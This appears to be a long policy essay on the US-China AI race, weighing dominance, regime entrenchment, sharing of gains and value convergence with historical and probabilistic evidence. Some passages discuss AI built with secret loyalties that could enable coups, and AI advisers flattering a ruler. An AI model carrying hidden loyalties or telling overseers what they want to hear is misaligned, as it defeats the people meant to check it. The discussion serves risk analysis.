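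Building military AI is poor evidence that a rival wants to dominate others, because a frightened state would probably build it too. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the rival wants to dominate others and a 70 percent chance that it only wants to be safe. If an aggressive state would build military AI 95 percent of the time and a frightened one 90 percent, seeing the rival build it raises the chance that it is aggressive only from 30 to 31 percent. Accepting foreign inspection of data centers would be far more informative. If a frightened state would accept it 60 percent of the time and an aggressive one 10 percent, acceptance would lower the chance of aggression from 30 to about 7 percent. These figures are invented, but governments would probably learn more by looking for things an aggressive state would be reluctant to do.

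Restraint can also be hard to interpret. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the different priorities of Chinese developers to both government policy and constraints on the industry. A country short of chips might concentrate on robots and factories whether or not it wanted superintelligence.

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies an older theory by Fearon to the same problem. States know more about their own strength and resolve than others do, and they often have reason to mislead them about both. States also can't easily bind themselves to their promises. China's leaders might sincerely promise not to use a decisive advantage, but nobody could make them or their successors keep that promise once they had the advantage. The same is true of an American president, who could be out of office before the promise mattered.

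Fear of a rival's victory can also provoke the aggression it predicts. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Either move would look like proof that China had always wanted to dominate, though China might have acted only because it feared American domination.

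### If winning does not bring dominance

If a lead in AI doesn't bring dominance, losing the race is much less threatening to most people outside China. Taiwan would still be in danger, and China could still pressure neighbors that lack nuclear weapons. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that other countries could resist together and catch up in time.

The estimated chance of dominance can greatly affect how much risk a person would accept. Person A in the earlier example, who at first took dominance for granted, would accept up to a 78 percent risk of catastrophe to prevent a rival's victory. If A instead gives dominance the 20 percent chance worked out at the start of this section, that limit falls to about 44 percent, which is still very high, without any change in A's values.

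Winning is also worth less to the home state if it can't dominate other countries either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with a payoff table in which each country gets 3 if neither races. On the usual view, a country that races alone gets 4, so it has a reason to race even if its rival holds back. They lower the 4 to 3 because dominance is doubtful, which removes the gain from racing alone. The numbers only rank the outcomes, and a government that valued wealth or prestige highly might still rank racing alone first.

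Even if no one abroad were in danger, it would be a very great harm if AI helped the Party watch and repress more than a billion people. But the Party wouldn't need to win to do this, because AI a few months behind the best would probably be enough. An American victory would spare people in China only if the United States then used its lead to change how Beijing governs them. To force that change on a nuclear-armed government, the United States would need the dominance that Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to give anyone.

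## Would the winning regime loosen or tighten its rule?

Persons A and B in the earlier example disagree only about whether the rival's regime would liberalize after winning. A gives it a 10 percent chance and B gives it 60 percent. The evidence is mixed and mostly old, though people who hold either view often talk as if it were obvious.

A government can loosen its rule by letting people say, read and do more of what they like, or by letting them vote it out of office. China did a good deal of the first between the late 1970s and the 2000s and almost none of the second. A regime that grew milder but never gave up power would still be entrenched. In the formula, its mildness would raise the value of entrenched rule (E) but not the chance of liberalization (q).

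### How AI could make a regime permanent

The argument for entrenchment begins with the claim that repression has always needed many willing people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that autocrats depend on humans to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. This dependence has made repression harder but hasn't reliably prevented it. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German security forces did not shoot. The regime had roughly 90,000 full-time secret police for 16 million people, and it collapsed within months. But four months earlier, the Chinese army had cleared Tiananmen Square. One general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops into Beijing, and the Party found other officers who would.

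The second premise is that AI systems run by a small group could replace these people. Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and also follow every citizen. An AI that read all of a country's messages might list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so. Another might get to know each person over years and use what it learned to shape their opinions.

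If both premises are true, the usual causes of regime collapse might no longer apply. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, mention several, including lost wars, economic crises, foreign pressure and the death of a founding dictator. Coups are another common cause. Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, studied 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that coups removed about two-thirds of them and popular uprisings about one in ten.

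| How a regime falls | Example | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Officers or officials overthrow it | Portugal, 1974 | Weapons that obey only the ruler leave officers with little to command |
| Crowds protest and the police won't shoot | East Germany, 1989 | Surveillance finds the organizers early, and drones don't refuse orders |
| The ruler dies | Spain, 1975 | AI carries on with the dead ruler's instructions |
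| The economy fails | Indonesia, 1998 | AI prevents some blunders and makes the state less dependent on its workers |
| It loses a war or a foreign protector | Argentina, 1983 | A state that dominates all others has no stronger enemy |

Only the last of these changes depends on winning. Amodei accepts this, and warns that even if several powers with strong AI balanced one another, each could still repress its own people. Winning would free a regime from foreign pressure only if it brought dominance.

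A ruler's death has often been an opportunity for reform, because successors have their own ideas. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) explains how AI could remove that opportunity. People reinterpret a constitution or a founder's writings over the generations, but a computer can store a detailed description of someone's goals and correct any copying errors. AI systems could interpret and enforce those goals, and other copies could check whether any system had begun to drift from them. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution built this way could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

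The conclusion that a tyranny could last millions of years depends on two conditions. The AI must reliably pursue the goals it was given, and the institution must be strong enough to defeat outside threats. Someone who thinks that the rival would probably lose control of its AI, or that it could not dominate other countries, should therefore give much less weight to that outcome. A tyranny that lasted a century could still be terrible, and it would not require either condition to hold as fully.

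### What AI has done for repression so far

Some evidence on the second premise comes from purchases by Chinese police. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest with police purchasing records. The data covered 9,267 incidents and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*. Local police bought more facial-recognition AI in the three months after an episode of unrest.

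Telling whether the purchases worked is harder, because police buy more of this technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but not how much AI the police already own. Weather that usually encourages unrest led to less unrest where the police had accumulated more AI. AI bought by other government agencies made no such difference, so the result probably isn't just a sign that wealthier or more modern places are calmer.

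Police agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff and shifted toward skilled desk jobs. This fits the entrenchment argument, though on a small scale. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their unrest data come from news reports, so tighter control of local news could look like a fall in unrest. Cameras without facial recognition seem to do less. They discourage protests within about 200 meters, but some of those protests may move a few streets away, and the total number of protests in the city doesn't fall.

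Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, describes China's surveillance system as corrupt, costly and dependent on a lot of human effort, and says the Party wants a version that drones, autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots could largely run. China Media Project found institutions across the country proposing to feed camera footage, social media posts and reports from social services into AI that would predict crimes. For now, control also depends on neighborhood committees, local officials and community police stations, as PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* points out. People still protest over seized land and unpaid wages, and in 2022 they protested against the pandemic lockdowns.

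Any system for predicting disloyalty also makes mistakes. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that rulers have to choose between a sensitive system, which punishes loyal people and turns them against the government, and a lenient one, which misses real threats. Suppose 14,000 of China's 1.4 billion people are organizing serious opposition, and an AI judges 99 percent of people correctly. It would find nearly all of the 14,000, but it would also accuse about 14 million innocent people, a thousand for every real organizer.

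These invented figures show why prediction alone isn't enough, but they don't refute Amodei. A much more capable AI would make fewer mistakes and could investigate each of the 14 million further at little cost. It could also watch them all so that the state arrested only those who acted. Weber expects human unpredictability to remain the Party's weak point, especially when officials blunder and cause hardship. This seems right for the next few years, but it is much less certain if AI can do everything a secret policeman can.

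### How often dictatorships have given way

The rate at which dictatorships have become democracies gives a starting estimate of q. Przeworski and Limongi classified the regimes of 135 countries in each year between about 1950 and 1990. They treated successive dictatorships in a country as one continuous spell, so they counted only changes to democracy. They found 49 such changes in 2,380 country-years of dictatorship, or about 2.1 percent a year.

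At that rate, a dictatorship has a 61 percent chance of becoming a democracy within 45 years. B's estimate is therefore about average for a postwar dictatorship. A's 10 percent implies a rate of 0.23 percent a year, so A must believe that the rival's regime would be about nine times as durable as the average.

China's regime is probably more durable than average. The Communist Party has ruled for 77 years, three years longer than the communists ruled Russia. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) has data on 280 autocratic regimes. Those built around a party tend to outlast those run by military officers or a single strongman, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. The collapse of Party rule would therefore not guarantee freedom, though people who hope for a collapse often assume it would.

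It is hard to get from "more durable" to "nine times as durable" on this evidence alone. A is true only if AI accounts for much of the difference.

### Would prosperity bring democracy?

One argument that the regime would loosen its rule is that AI would make the country rich, and rich countries tend to be democracies. Political scientists have argued about this pattern since 1959, when the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset linked democracy to economic development.

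Przeworski and Limongi identified two possible explanations for the pattern. Dictatorships might become democracies as they get richer, or democracies might begin at any income but survive only in rich countries. They found strong evidence for the second explanation. In countries with incomes below $1,000 per person (in 1985 dollars, adjusted for local prices), a democracy had a 12.5 percent chance of collapsing in any year. The 32 democracies with incomes above $6,055 lasted a combined 736 years, and none collapsed.

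They found much less evidence that wealth ends dictatorships. The chance of a transition rose from 0.7 percent a year in the poorest dictatorships to 6.4 percent at incomes between $5,001 and $6,000, then fell to 4.8 percent above that. They concluded that no level of income predicts when a dictatorship will end. But the fall above $6,000 rests on just three transitions in 62 country-years, so it could easily be chance. Boix and Stokes (2003) challenged their conclusion, estimating that some dictatorships that reached $12,000 per person would be expected to democratize within about three years.

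In *Income and Democracy* (2008), Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues tested whether wealth causes democracy. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but something in the two countries' histories might explain both differences. So they compared each country with itself over time, to see whether Colombia, for example, became more democratic as it became richer. They found no such relationship between 1970 and 1995, or over the whole twentieth century. They also looked at changes in income that probably had no direct effect on politics, such as those caused by growth in a country's trading partners, and again found no effect on democracy.

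Over 500 years, however, the countries that grew most also became more democratic. Acemoglu and colleagues think that events such as colonization set some countries on a path to wealth and democracy and others on one to poverty and dictatorship. Other economists dispute the results for shorter periods. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that their method was bound to find no significant effect of income on democracy, and that a small change to it reveals a strong one. In *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures* (2012), Cervellati, Jung and colleagues tested whether the effect differs between countries. They later reported a positive effect in countries that had never been colonies and a negative one in former colonies, which could cancel out in an average.

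Even if wealth did bring democracy in the past, wealth from AI might not. Przeworski and Limongi summarize the usual account, in which a modern economy needs the active cooperation of its workers. Workers know things their bosses don't, they organize, and the government can no longer run the country by command. If AI did most of the work, rulers could become rich without anyone's cooperation. Their country would resemble an oil state more than South Korea. Przeworski and Limongi left out countries that got at least half their income from oil. Saudi Arabia and Qatar have been rich for decades, and neither has become a democracy.

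### Would secure rulers need less repression?

Another argument for loosening is that AI would entrench the regime permanently and so make it fairly mild. Rulers censor and imprison people largely because they are afraid of losing power. If everyone knew that nobody could overthrow the Party, a critical article or a march would no longer threaten it, and drones could stop the few people who turned to violence. The Party might then let everyone else speak freely.

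One objection to the prediction that the winning regime would loosen its rule is that secure autocracies have seldom done so. Stalin had defeated all his rivals before the Great Terror of 1937 and 1938, in which his government executed about 700,000 people. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since the 1940s, and the country is still among the most repressive in the world. Some rulers also repress people for reasons other than fear, such as wanting to remake society or suppress a religion. A critic might add that free speech is worth much less when people can't use it to change anything.

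Powerful regimes have also loosened their rule. After Stalin died, Khrushchev released large numbers of political prisoners without any serious threat to Party rule. No ruler has ever been as secure as the winner is assumed to be. Stalin was powerful but saw plots everywhere, so an invulnerable ruler might not act as he did. But AI might not make rulers feel secure, because they would fear the engineers and generals who controlled it.

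This argument deserves more attention, but it mostly concerns how people would live under permanent rule. By its logic, rulers would have a reason to tolerate critics but not to hold an election they might lose.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea show what has led authoritarian governments to give up power. Both grew rich under dictatorships allied with the United States, and both became democracies within a few years of each other.

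In South Korea, the pressure came mainly from the public. In June 1987 huge crowds demanded a direct presential election, a year before Seoul was due to host the Olympic Games. The government gave in, and its own candidate won because the opposition had split. Przeworski and Limongi write that South Korea is perhaps one of the few countries that developed under a dictatorship and then threw it off at about the expected income.

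Taiwan's ruling party loosened its rule earlier relative to the threat it faced. It lifted martial law in 1987, allowed opposition parties, won the first direct presidential election in 1996 and held power until 2000. By 1979, Taiwan had passed the income at which Przeworski and Limongi would expect a democracy, but they doubt that income was the cause. If the dictatorship had faced a 2 percent chance of ending each year for reasons unrelated to income, it would have had about an even chance of ending by 1995 even without economic growth. They think the reasons were geopolitical. Taiwan had lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971 and formal American recognition in 1979, and it needed foreign support.

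Slater and Wong (2022), in *From Development to Democracy*, argue that ruling parties like Taiwan's allow democracy because they are strong enough to expect to win elections. This offers some hope about China, where the Party might well win a free election. But they say parties do this after some sign that their power has begun to decline, while they can still set the terms. A regime with a decisive lead in AI might never see such a sign. Unlike Taiwan and South Korea, it also wouldn't need a foreign protector. Singapore, which had the highest income of any dictatorship in Przeworski and Limongi's data, wasn't under strong pressure from either decline or a foreign protector, and the same party has governed it since 1959.

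### Two predictions that can be scored

In November 1979 the American political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick published *Dictatorships and Double Standards*, an essay that helped make her Ronald Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations. She observed that right-wing autocracies sometimes became democracies but that no communist country had. She wrote that the history of the century gave "no grounds for expecting that radical totalitarian regimes will transform themselves".

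Within twelve years of Kirkpatrick's prediction, communist rule had ended in the Soviet Union and throughout Eastern Europe. In Hungary the ruling party negotiated its own exit from power, an outcome close to what she thought no one should expect. Yet communist parties still govern China, Vietnam, Laos, Cuba and North Korea. Her prediction was wrong as a general rule, but it has held for 47 years in China, the country that matters most here.

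Her mistake was to rely on a record that had no exceptions but was short and made up of cases that were not independent. Several of the Eastern European regimes depended on the Soviet army, so when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped protecting them, they fell together. The lack of a counterexample is weak evidence when so few cases could have provided one, and this also applies to the claim that secure autocracies don't relax.

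Others predicted that China's regime would loosen its rule. In March 2000 Bill Clinton, arguing for China's entry into the World Trade Organization, said that joining meant agreeing to import economic freedom, "one of democracy's most cherished values". He joked that controlling the internet would be like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. In *The Short March* (1996), the economist Henry Rowen had predicted that China would become a democracy around 2015.

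China's income per person has grown more than fivefold since 2000, and the Communist Party still doesn't allow national elections. In 2018 it removed the limit on presidential terms. It has controlled the internet fairly effectively. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) quotes Amodei as saying that liberalization through trade "very much didn't happen".

Rowen's prediction was clearly wrong, and the vaguer hope that trade would bring democracy to China has not come true so far. But this failure is weaker evidence about China's future than people often suppose. At the average postwar rate, a dictatorship has a 59 percent chance of surviving any 25-year period, so the Chinese regime's survival since 2001 would not have been surprising even if it were an ordinary dictatorship. The people who expected trade to bring democracy were overconfident about the date, but the claim that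 China will never liberalize is stronger than theirs and rests on the same 25 years.

Corr supports a newer version of the hope. In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that democracies with a commanding lead in AI could offer its benefits to countries that stopped competing with them, and could use AI to get information past censors. Corr believes this could help the Chinese people win democratic reforms themselves. Amodei was more cautious, and wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy. The proposal also depends on China losing, so it gives no reason to expect that China would loosen its rule if it won.

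### The same question for the home state

An American victory would protect freedom only if the United States stayed free after winning. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that it probably wouldn't. People who want to race assume that superintelligence could overpower any foreign military. If so, the company, official or agency that controlled it would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States. Congress and the courts would have to rely on the controller's goodwill. A race would make this worse, because the winner would have built its AI quickly and in secret.

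Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by a democratic United States would be better than one led by China, but they argue that the race might destroy the democracy that makes it better. Their argument applies most directly to people who expect an overwhelming superintelligence, but weaker AI could be dangerous too. Nuclear weapons help protect great powers from each other, but they don't protect citizens from their own government, so AI far too weak to dominate another great power could still be strong enough to dominate people at home, in either country.

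Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how this could happen. Coups have needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, many of whom might refuse. Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers:

- A head of state could replace these people with AI that was openly loyal to one person.
- Someone involved in building AI could give it secret loyalties, which would survive as the government and army came to depend on it.
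- A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup or break into military systems.

The proposed remedies include requiring AI to obey the law and not just its owner, testing it for secret loyalties, and sharing access to the best systems among several institutions. An American court or legislature could in principle enforce such rules. The Chinese Communist Party is unlikely to let anyone else check its power, though it would have its own reasons to test for secret loyalties, which a Chinese general or engineer could use to stage a coup. Such a coup would probably replace one autocrat with another.

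Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors he worries about, below the Chinese Communist Party and above AI companies, including his own. He proposes that democracies use AI for defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He thinks American law might not be enough to prevent such surveillance, because the government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution, and AI could now sort through them all to work out how loyal people are.

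This worry has already led to a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported that Anthropic had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

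The refusal doesn't prove that the government wanted to do either, since it might object to any supplier dictating terms. A company was also able to refuse its government in public and win in one court, which would be hard to imagine in China. But one company's refusal protects little when the government can turn to another. The appeals court also accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That concern has some merit, because a company that can decide what the army's AI will do has a good deal of power itself.

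American democracy has also weakened by several measures. Freedom House, which scores countries' political rights and civil liberties out of 100, lowered the United States' score from 94 to 83 between 2010 and 2020. Bright Line Watch, which surveys political scientists, found that their average rating of American democracy fell from 67 to 55 out of 100 between November 2024 and February 2025. Freedom House gave China 9 in 2025, so the United States would have to decline much further to be comparable.

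Przeworski and Limongi found that no rich democracy collapsed, which is some comfort, since the United States easily counts as rich. They suggest that in a rich country, a would-be dictator gains less by seizing everything and loses more in the fighting. AI could reduce those losses by making a seizure of power quick and almost bloodless. The United States still seems much less likely than China to be under authoritarian rule a few decades after winning. The earlier example put the chance for the United States at 20 percent, and this evidence doesn't show whether that figure is too high or too low.

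### Why the past can settle so little

Przeworski and Limongi's data end in 1990, and those of Acemoglu and colleagues in 2000. Beraja and colleagues studied facial-recognition AI, which can't patrol a street or command a drone. In every case researchers have counted, rulers needed many people to work, spy and fight for them. According to the entrenchment argument, AI will end this need. A long record of dictatorships falling when soldiers changed sides can't refute this argument, which concerns a world with hardly any soldiers.

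The same record can't support the argument either. The argument depends on a theory about why regimes fall and a forecast of what AI will be able to do. People have misjudged how technology would affect politics before, as Clinton did when he expected the internet to defeat China's censors.

A sensible estimate therefore has to combine the historical rate with the chance that AI makes it obsolete. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI will or won't be able to replace soldiers and police. If it can't, they use the historical figure, a 61 percent chance that the regime liberalizes within 45 years. If it can, they lower that chance to 5 percent. Their overall estimate is 33 percent, about halfway between A and B. If they share A and B's values, they would accept up to about a 66 percent risk of catastrophe to keep the rival from winning.

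## Would the winner share the gains?

Whether the winner would share its gains from AI is a separate prediction from whether it would loosen its rule, since a regime that never did so could still make people rich, and a free country could leave most of its wealth to a few owners. The prediction about sharing matters most to people who expect a rival's victory to bring poverty. Suppose person A from the earlier example thinks so badly of entrenched rule mainly because A expects most of the world to live in poverty under it. If A became convinced that the winner would share, A might come to value entrenched rule as highly as person C does, and would then accept no more risk than C to stop the rival. But if A's concern was the loss of freedom, learning that the winner would share wouldn't change A's judgment.

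### Who would get a share, and why

A state can share its gains with its own citizens and give foreigners nothing. China has about 17 percent of the world's people and the United States about 4 percent. If each shared its gains only at home, a Chinese victory would enrich about four times as many people as an American one, and anyone comparing the two outcomes impartially has to count this difference.

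The winner might share its gains because it cared about other people, or in exchange for their work, votes, trade or military bases. If it became rich enough that sharing cost it almost nothing, even a little goodwill could lead it to give a lot. But a state that neither cared about foreigners nor needed them would have no reason to give anything, however rich it was.

### The abundance argument

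The world produces roughly $120 trillion a year. If AI multiplied that by a hundred, 1 percent of the new output would equal everything the world produces today, or more than $14,000 a year for each person. The winner could keep 99 percent and still end poverty everywhere. If AI multiplied only the winner's economy by a hundred, 1 percent of it would equal that country's present output, which is about a quarter of world output for the United States and a sixth for China.

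This argument assumes enormous growth. At 3 percent a year, an economy takes about 156 years to grow a hundredfold. At 30 percent it takes less than 18, but no large economy has ever grown that fast for long. If AI brought only tenfold growth, 1 percent of world output would be about $1,400 a person, which would help the poorest a great deal but most other people very little.

The argument also assumes that the winner has at least slight goodwill toward foreigners. Growth can make the amount needed very small, but it won't help if the winner has none. Suppose an extra dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the income. If the winner's citizens are 100 times as rich as people in a poor country, a dollar does 100 times as much good there as at home. The winner then has a reason to give if it cares about a foreigner more than a hundredth as much as about a citizen. If its citizens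 become 10,000 times as rich, that threshold falls to a ten-thousandth.

Finally, the winner would share only if it did not want to keep other countries weak. Money given for food can also pay for an army or a rival AI industry, so a winner that feared rivals might refuse to give even money it could easily spare. It would worry less about sending food and medicine than about sending chips.

### What plenty cannot supply

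Some goods stay scarce however much AI lets an economy produce. Only one government can control Taiwan, and only one country can be the most powerful. If everyone becomes a hundred times richer, each person's rank stays the same, so people who want to be above others are no more satisfied than before.

Power is especially hard to share in small amounts. One percent of the winner's wealth could transform a poor country, but 1 percent of the votes in a council would be worthless if the winner held the other 99 percent. So even if the abundance argument is right that people would not be poor under a foreign power, they could still fear being under one. AI can provide both wealth and power. A model that designs medicines may also be able to design weapons, so a winner might give away the medicines but keep the model.

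### Sharing at home

China's record so far doesn't support some people's expectation that it would share AI's wealth more equally because its government is socialist. According to Voronoi, a data site that cites the World Inequality Report 2026, the richest tenth of China's population receives about 43 percent of income and the poorest half receives 14 percent. The American figures are similar, with a slightly larger share going to the top.

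Redistribution is harder to compare. Axios (2017) reported that China had almost no net redistribution of income or wealth. That was probably an understatement, or at least depended on what one counts. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has it all. The Chinese state lowered the country's coefficient by about 0.10 in 2018, counting pensions and public spending on schools and health care. In the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, taxes and transfers lower it by about 0.15, from 0.473 to 0.324, according to China Daily. In the United States they lower it by a little over 0.1, even without counting schools and health care. America thus redistributes less than most rich countries but probably more than China.

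The policy brief *Does a weak social safety net hold back private consumption in China?* finds that China's social spending has more than doubled as a share of the economy since 2010, to about the level of Mexico or Turkey. The public seems to want this. *Inequality acceptance in China* (Urban 2025) describes a survey in which Chinese people, like Americans, thought hard work and talent were fairer sources of inequality than luck, but supported redistribution about as much as Germans did. Xi Jinping has campaigned for "common prosperity", though he also warned against "welfarism" that rewards the lazy. He might drop that objection if AI made welfare cheap, but the public couldn't vote him out if he kept it.

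### Aid and vaccines

The United States was the largest donor on the OECD's aid committee in 56 of the 66 years to 2025. Then the Trump administration abolished USAID, the main American aid agency. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) shows that American aid fell by 56.9 percent in 2025, to $29.0 billion, the largest cut by any donor on record. Core payments to the United Nations fell by 87.2 percent. DW reported that America now gives the least aid of the committee's 34 members relative to the size of its economy.

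America still gives much more than China. The OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles* put China's bilateral aid at $3.5 billion in 2024, about an eighth of the reduced American figure. China publishes few details, so estimates vary. *Chasing China* (Parks, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts its aid at about $5.7 billion in a typical year, but reports that new commitments fell to $1.9 billion in 2023, the lowest in two decades. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, concludes that China is neither willing nor able to replace what America has withdrawn. USAID had more than 10,000 staff, while China's aid agency had about 100 in 2021.

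The COVID-19 pandemic is a more mixed comparison. In the first half of 2021 China sent hundreds of millions of vaccine doses abroad, while the United States kept nearly all of its own for Americans. But China sold most of the doses it sent. Once Americans had enough, the United States gave away nearly 700 million, roughly twice as many as China donated. This partly supports the abundance argument, because America became generous when its spare doses had little value at home. It also shows a weakness in the argument, since people elsewhere died waiting for the surplus.

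### Loans

Parks and colleagues traced $2.2 trillion in loans and grants that China made between 2000 and 2023, and found that it lent $35 for every dollar it gave. China provided developing countries with $1.50 in combined loans and grants for every dollar the United States provided. Poor countries have built roads, railways and power stations with this money, and many could not have borrowed it elsewhere.

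They now have to pay it back. ONE's *China's “Great Reversal”* calculates that China went from providing a net $48 billion to poorer countries a decade ago to taking in a net $24 billion. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that China was a net drain on the finances of 18 developing countries in 2012 and 60 in 2023. The $2.2 trillion is therefore a poor guide to how much China would give away. These figures don't prove that China cheated anyone, because any lender that slows its lending will eventually take in more than it pays out.

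### Models, chips and export controls

China has lately been more open with AI itself than the United States. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* notes that developers anywhere can download and modify several leading Chinese models, unlike many of the best American ones. American companies also release open-weight models, but usually not their strongest. An open-weight model is an unusually secure gift because the giver can't take it back, though the recipient still needs chips to run it.

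But openness also suits a country that is behind, because it has more to gain and less to lose from it than a leader does. A company without the best model can win users by giving its model away, and according to TechRepublic, Beijing promoted open development to expand its influence abroad.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 suggest that its government takes a similar view. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the controls cover 23 AI technologies. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) adds that China would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. It could also restrict exports of models that have at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. If China kept that rule after taking the lead, it could withhold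 the models other countries most wanted.

The draft would still let foreigners use Chinese AI through apps, websites and programming interfaces, and it would exempt technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse. That is a respectable reason, since an AI that writes its own malicious software is dangerous no matter who uses it.

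The draft and the American restrictions on chips together suggest that both governments are more willing to sell the use of AI than to hand over the means of making or controlling it. A customer who depends on a foreign company's servers can get most of the benefits of AI until that company or its government cuts off the service. These policies suggest that either country, if it won, would want to keep others weak, at least as long as it had a serious competitor.

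### What each side promises

The American government's program for spreading its AI abroad is an export plan. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the program's stated objective is to strengthen American leadership by deploying complete packages of American AI technology overseas. The analysts fear that a country's ability to build critical digital infrastructure may come to depend on White House approval. They have a side in the dispute, but an American would probably worry about a similar arrangement centered on Beijing.

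China's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes open-source models and international cooperation, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. China also proposed a world AI cooperation organization that month, and its Global Development Initiative promises benefits for all, with no country left behind. These statements are warmer than the American ones, but neither government has promised other countries a fixed share of what it would gain by winning.

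A promise to share the gains would be easiest to obtain now, while neither side knows who will win. The two states could promise each other 1 percent of any enormous gain. Some researchers have proposed a similar "windfall clause" for companies, which would commit in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. A court can enforce a company's contract but not a dominant state's promise. States could partly solve this by transferring assets before the race is over, such as data centers on foreign soil or shares in AI companies. A winner strong enough to dominate everyone could still seize the data centers, but it would have to break its word openly.

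### A winner that needs nobody

Countries give much of today's aid to get something in return. SIPRI finds that Chinese aid has served Beijing's strategic interests for seven decades. In the 1950s and 1960s, China was poor but gave a lot relative to its income because it wanted diplomatic recognition. Later it wanted oil and customers, and it still wants votes at the United Nations. American aid has also won allies and influence. A winner that dominated the world would not need these things, so we should expect it to give less for such reasons than either country does now.

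Getting richer has not made either country more generous. Parks and colleagues found that aid fell from 22 percent of China's overseas lending and giving in 2000 to 1 percent in 2023, while its people became several times better off. America was richer than ever when it made its record cut to aid. The cut also shows how much American goodwill depends on who is in office. US programs against HIV have saved millions of lives, most of them in countries that could offer little in return, which is better evidence of goodwill than anything in China's record. But if winning left one leader or faction permanently in charge, their attitude would matter far more than the country's average over sixty years.

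Rulers of oil states already depend little on their people's work, and they have differed widely in how much wealth they share. Qatar and Kuwait give their citizens free health care and public jobs, and collect no income tax from them. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family has taken much of the oil money, and most people are still poor. Even in Qatar and Kuwait, the foreign workers who make up most of the population get few of these benefits. A government that doesn't depend on its people's work may therefore share or not, as its rulers choose, and when it does, citizens get much more than outsiders. The comparison with the winner of an AI race is imperfect, since the Gulf rulers have few citizens to provide for and still need foreign protection.

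With enough growth, even a stingy winner might end extreme poverty. The United States now gives about 0.1 percent of its output as aid, and China about 0.02 percent. If their economies grew a hundredfold and these shares stayed the same, American aid would be worth about $3,600 a year to each of the world's 800 million or so poorest people, and Chinese aid about $440. The World Bank's poverty line is about $1,100 a year. Either winner would quite likely keep more than 99 percent of its gains, and at present rates of giving, an American winner would do more for the poorest foreigners. But keeping most of the gains would be a disaster for those people only if growth fell far short of a hundredfold or the winner stopped giving altogether.

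## Would different values converge under reflection?

A winner that kept its power and most of its wealth might still do good in the long run if it came to want the right things. Some people expect this because they think anyone who learned enough and thought carefully for long enough would arrive at much the same values, whether they started as a Communist Party official or an American senator. If they are right, who wins at AI matters less over the centuries, though it could still matter enormously to the people who live under the winner in the meantime.

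Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, reports that a surprising number of people who read early drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a nearly ideal future. They thought the dictator could do this by working out what was best, coming to want it and using AI to achieve it.

### Four claims in one

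The winner's identity stops mattering in the long run only if four things are true:

- People with different values would come to agree if they were well informed and thought long and carefully.
- The winner would actually reflect in this way.
- Nothing would corrupt the process, such as AI advisers that told the winner what it wanted to hear.
- The winner would act on its conclusions, even if they went against its interests.

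People who expect convergence often argue only for the claim about agreement and assume the other three. But someone who gives each claim a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones above it are true, should give all four together only a 24 percent chance.

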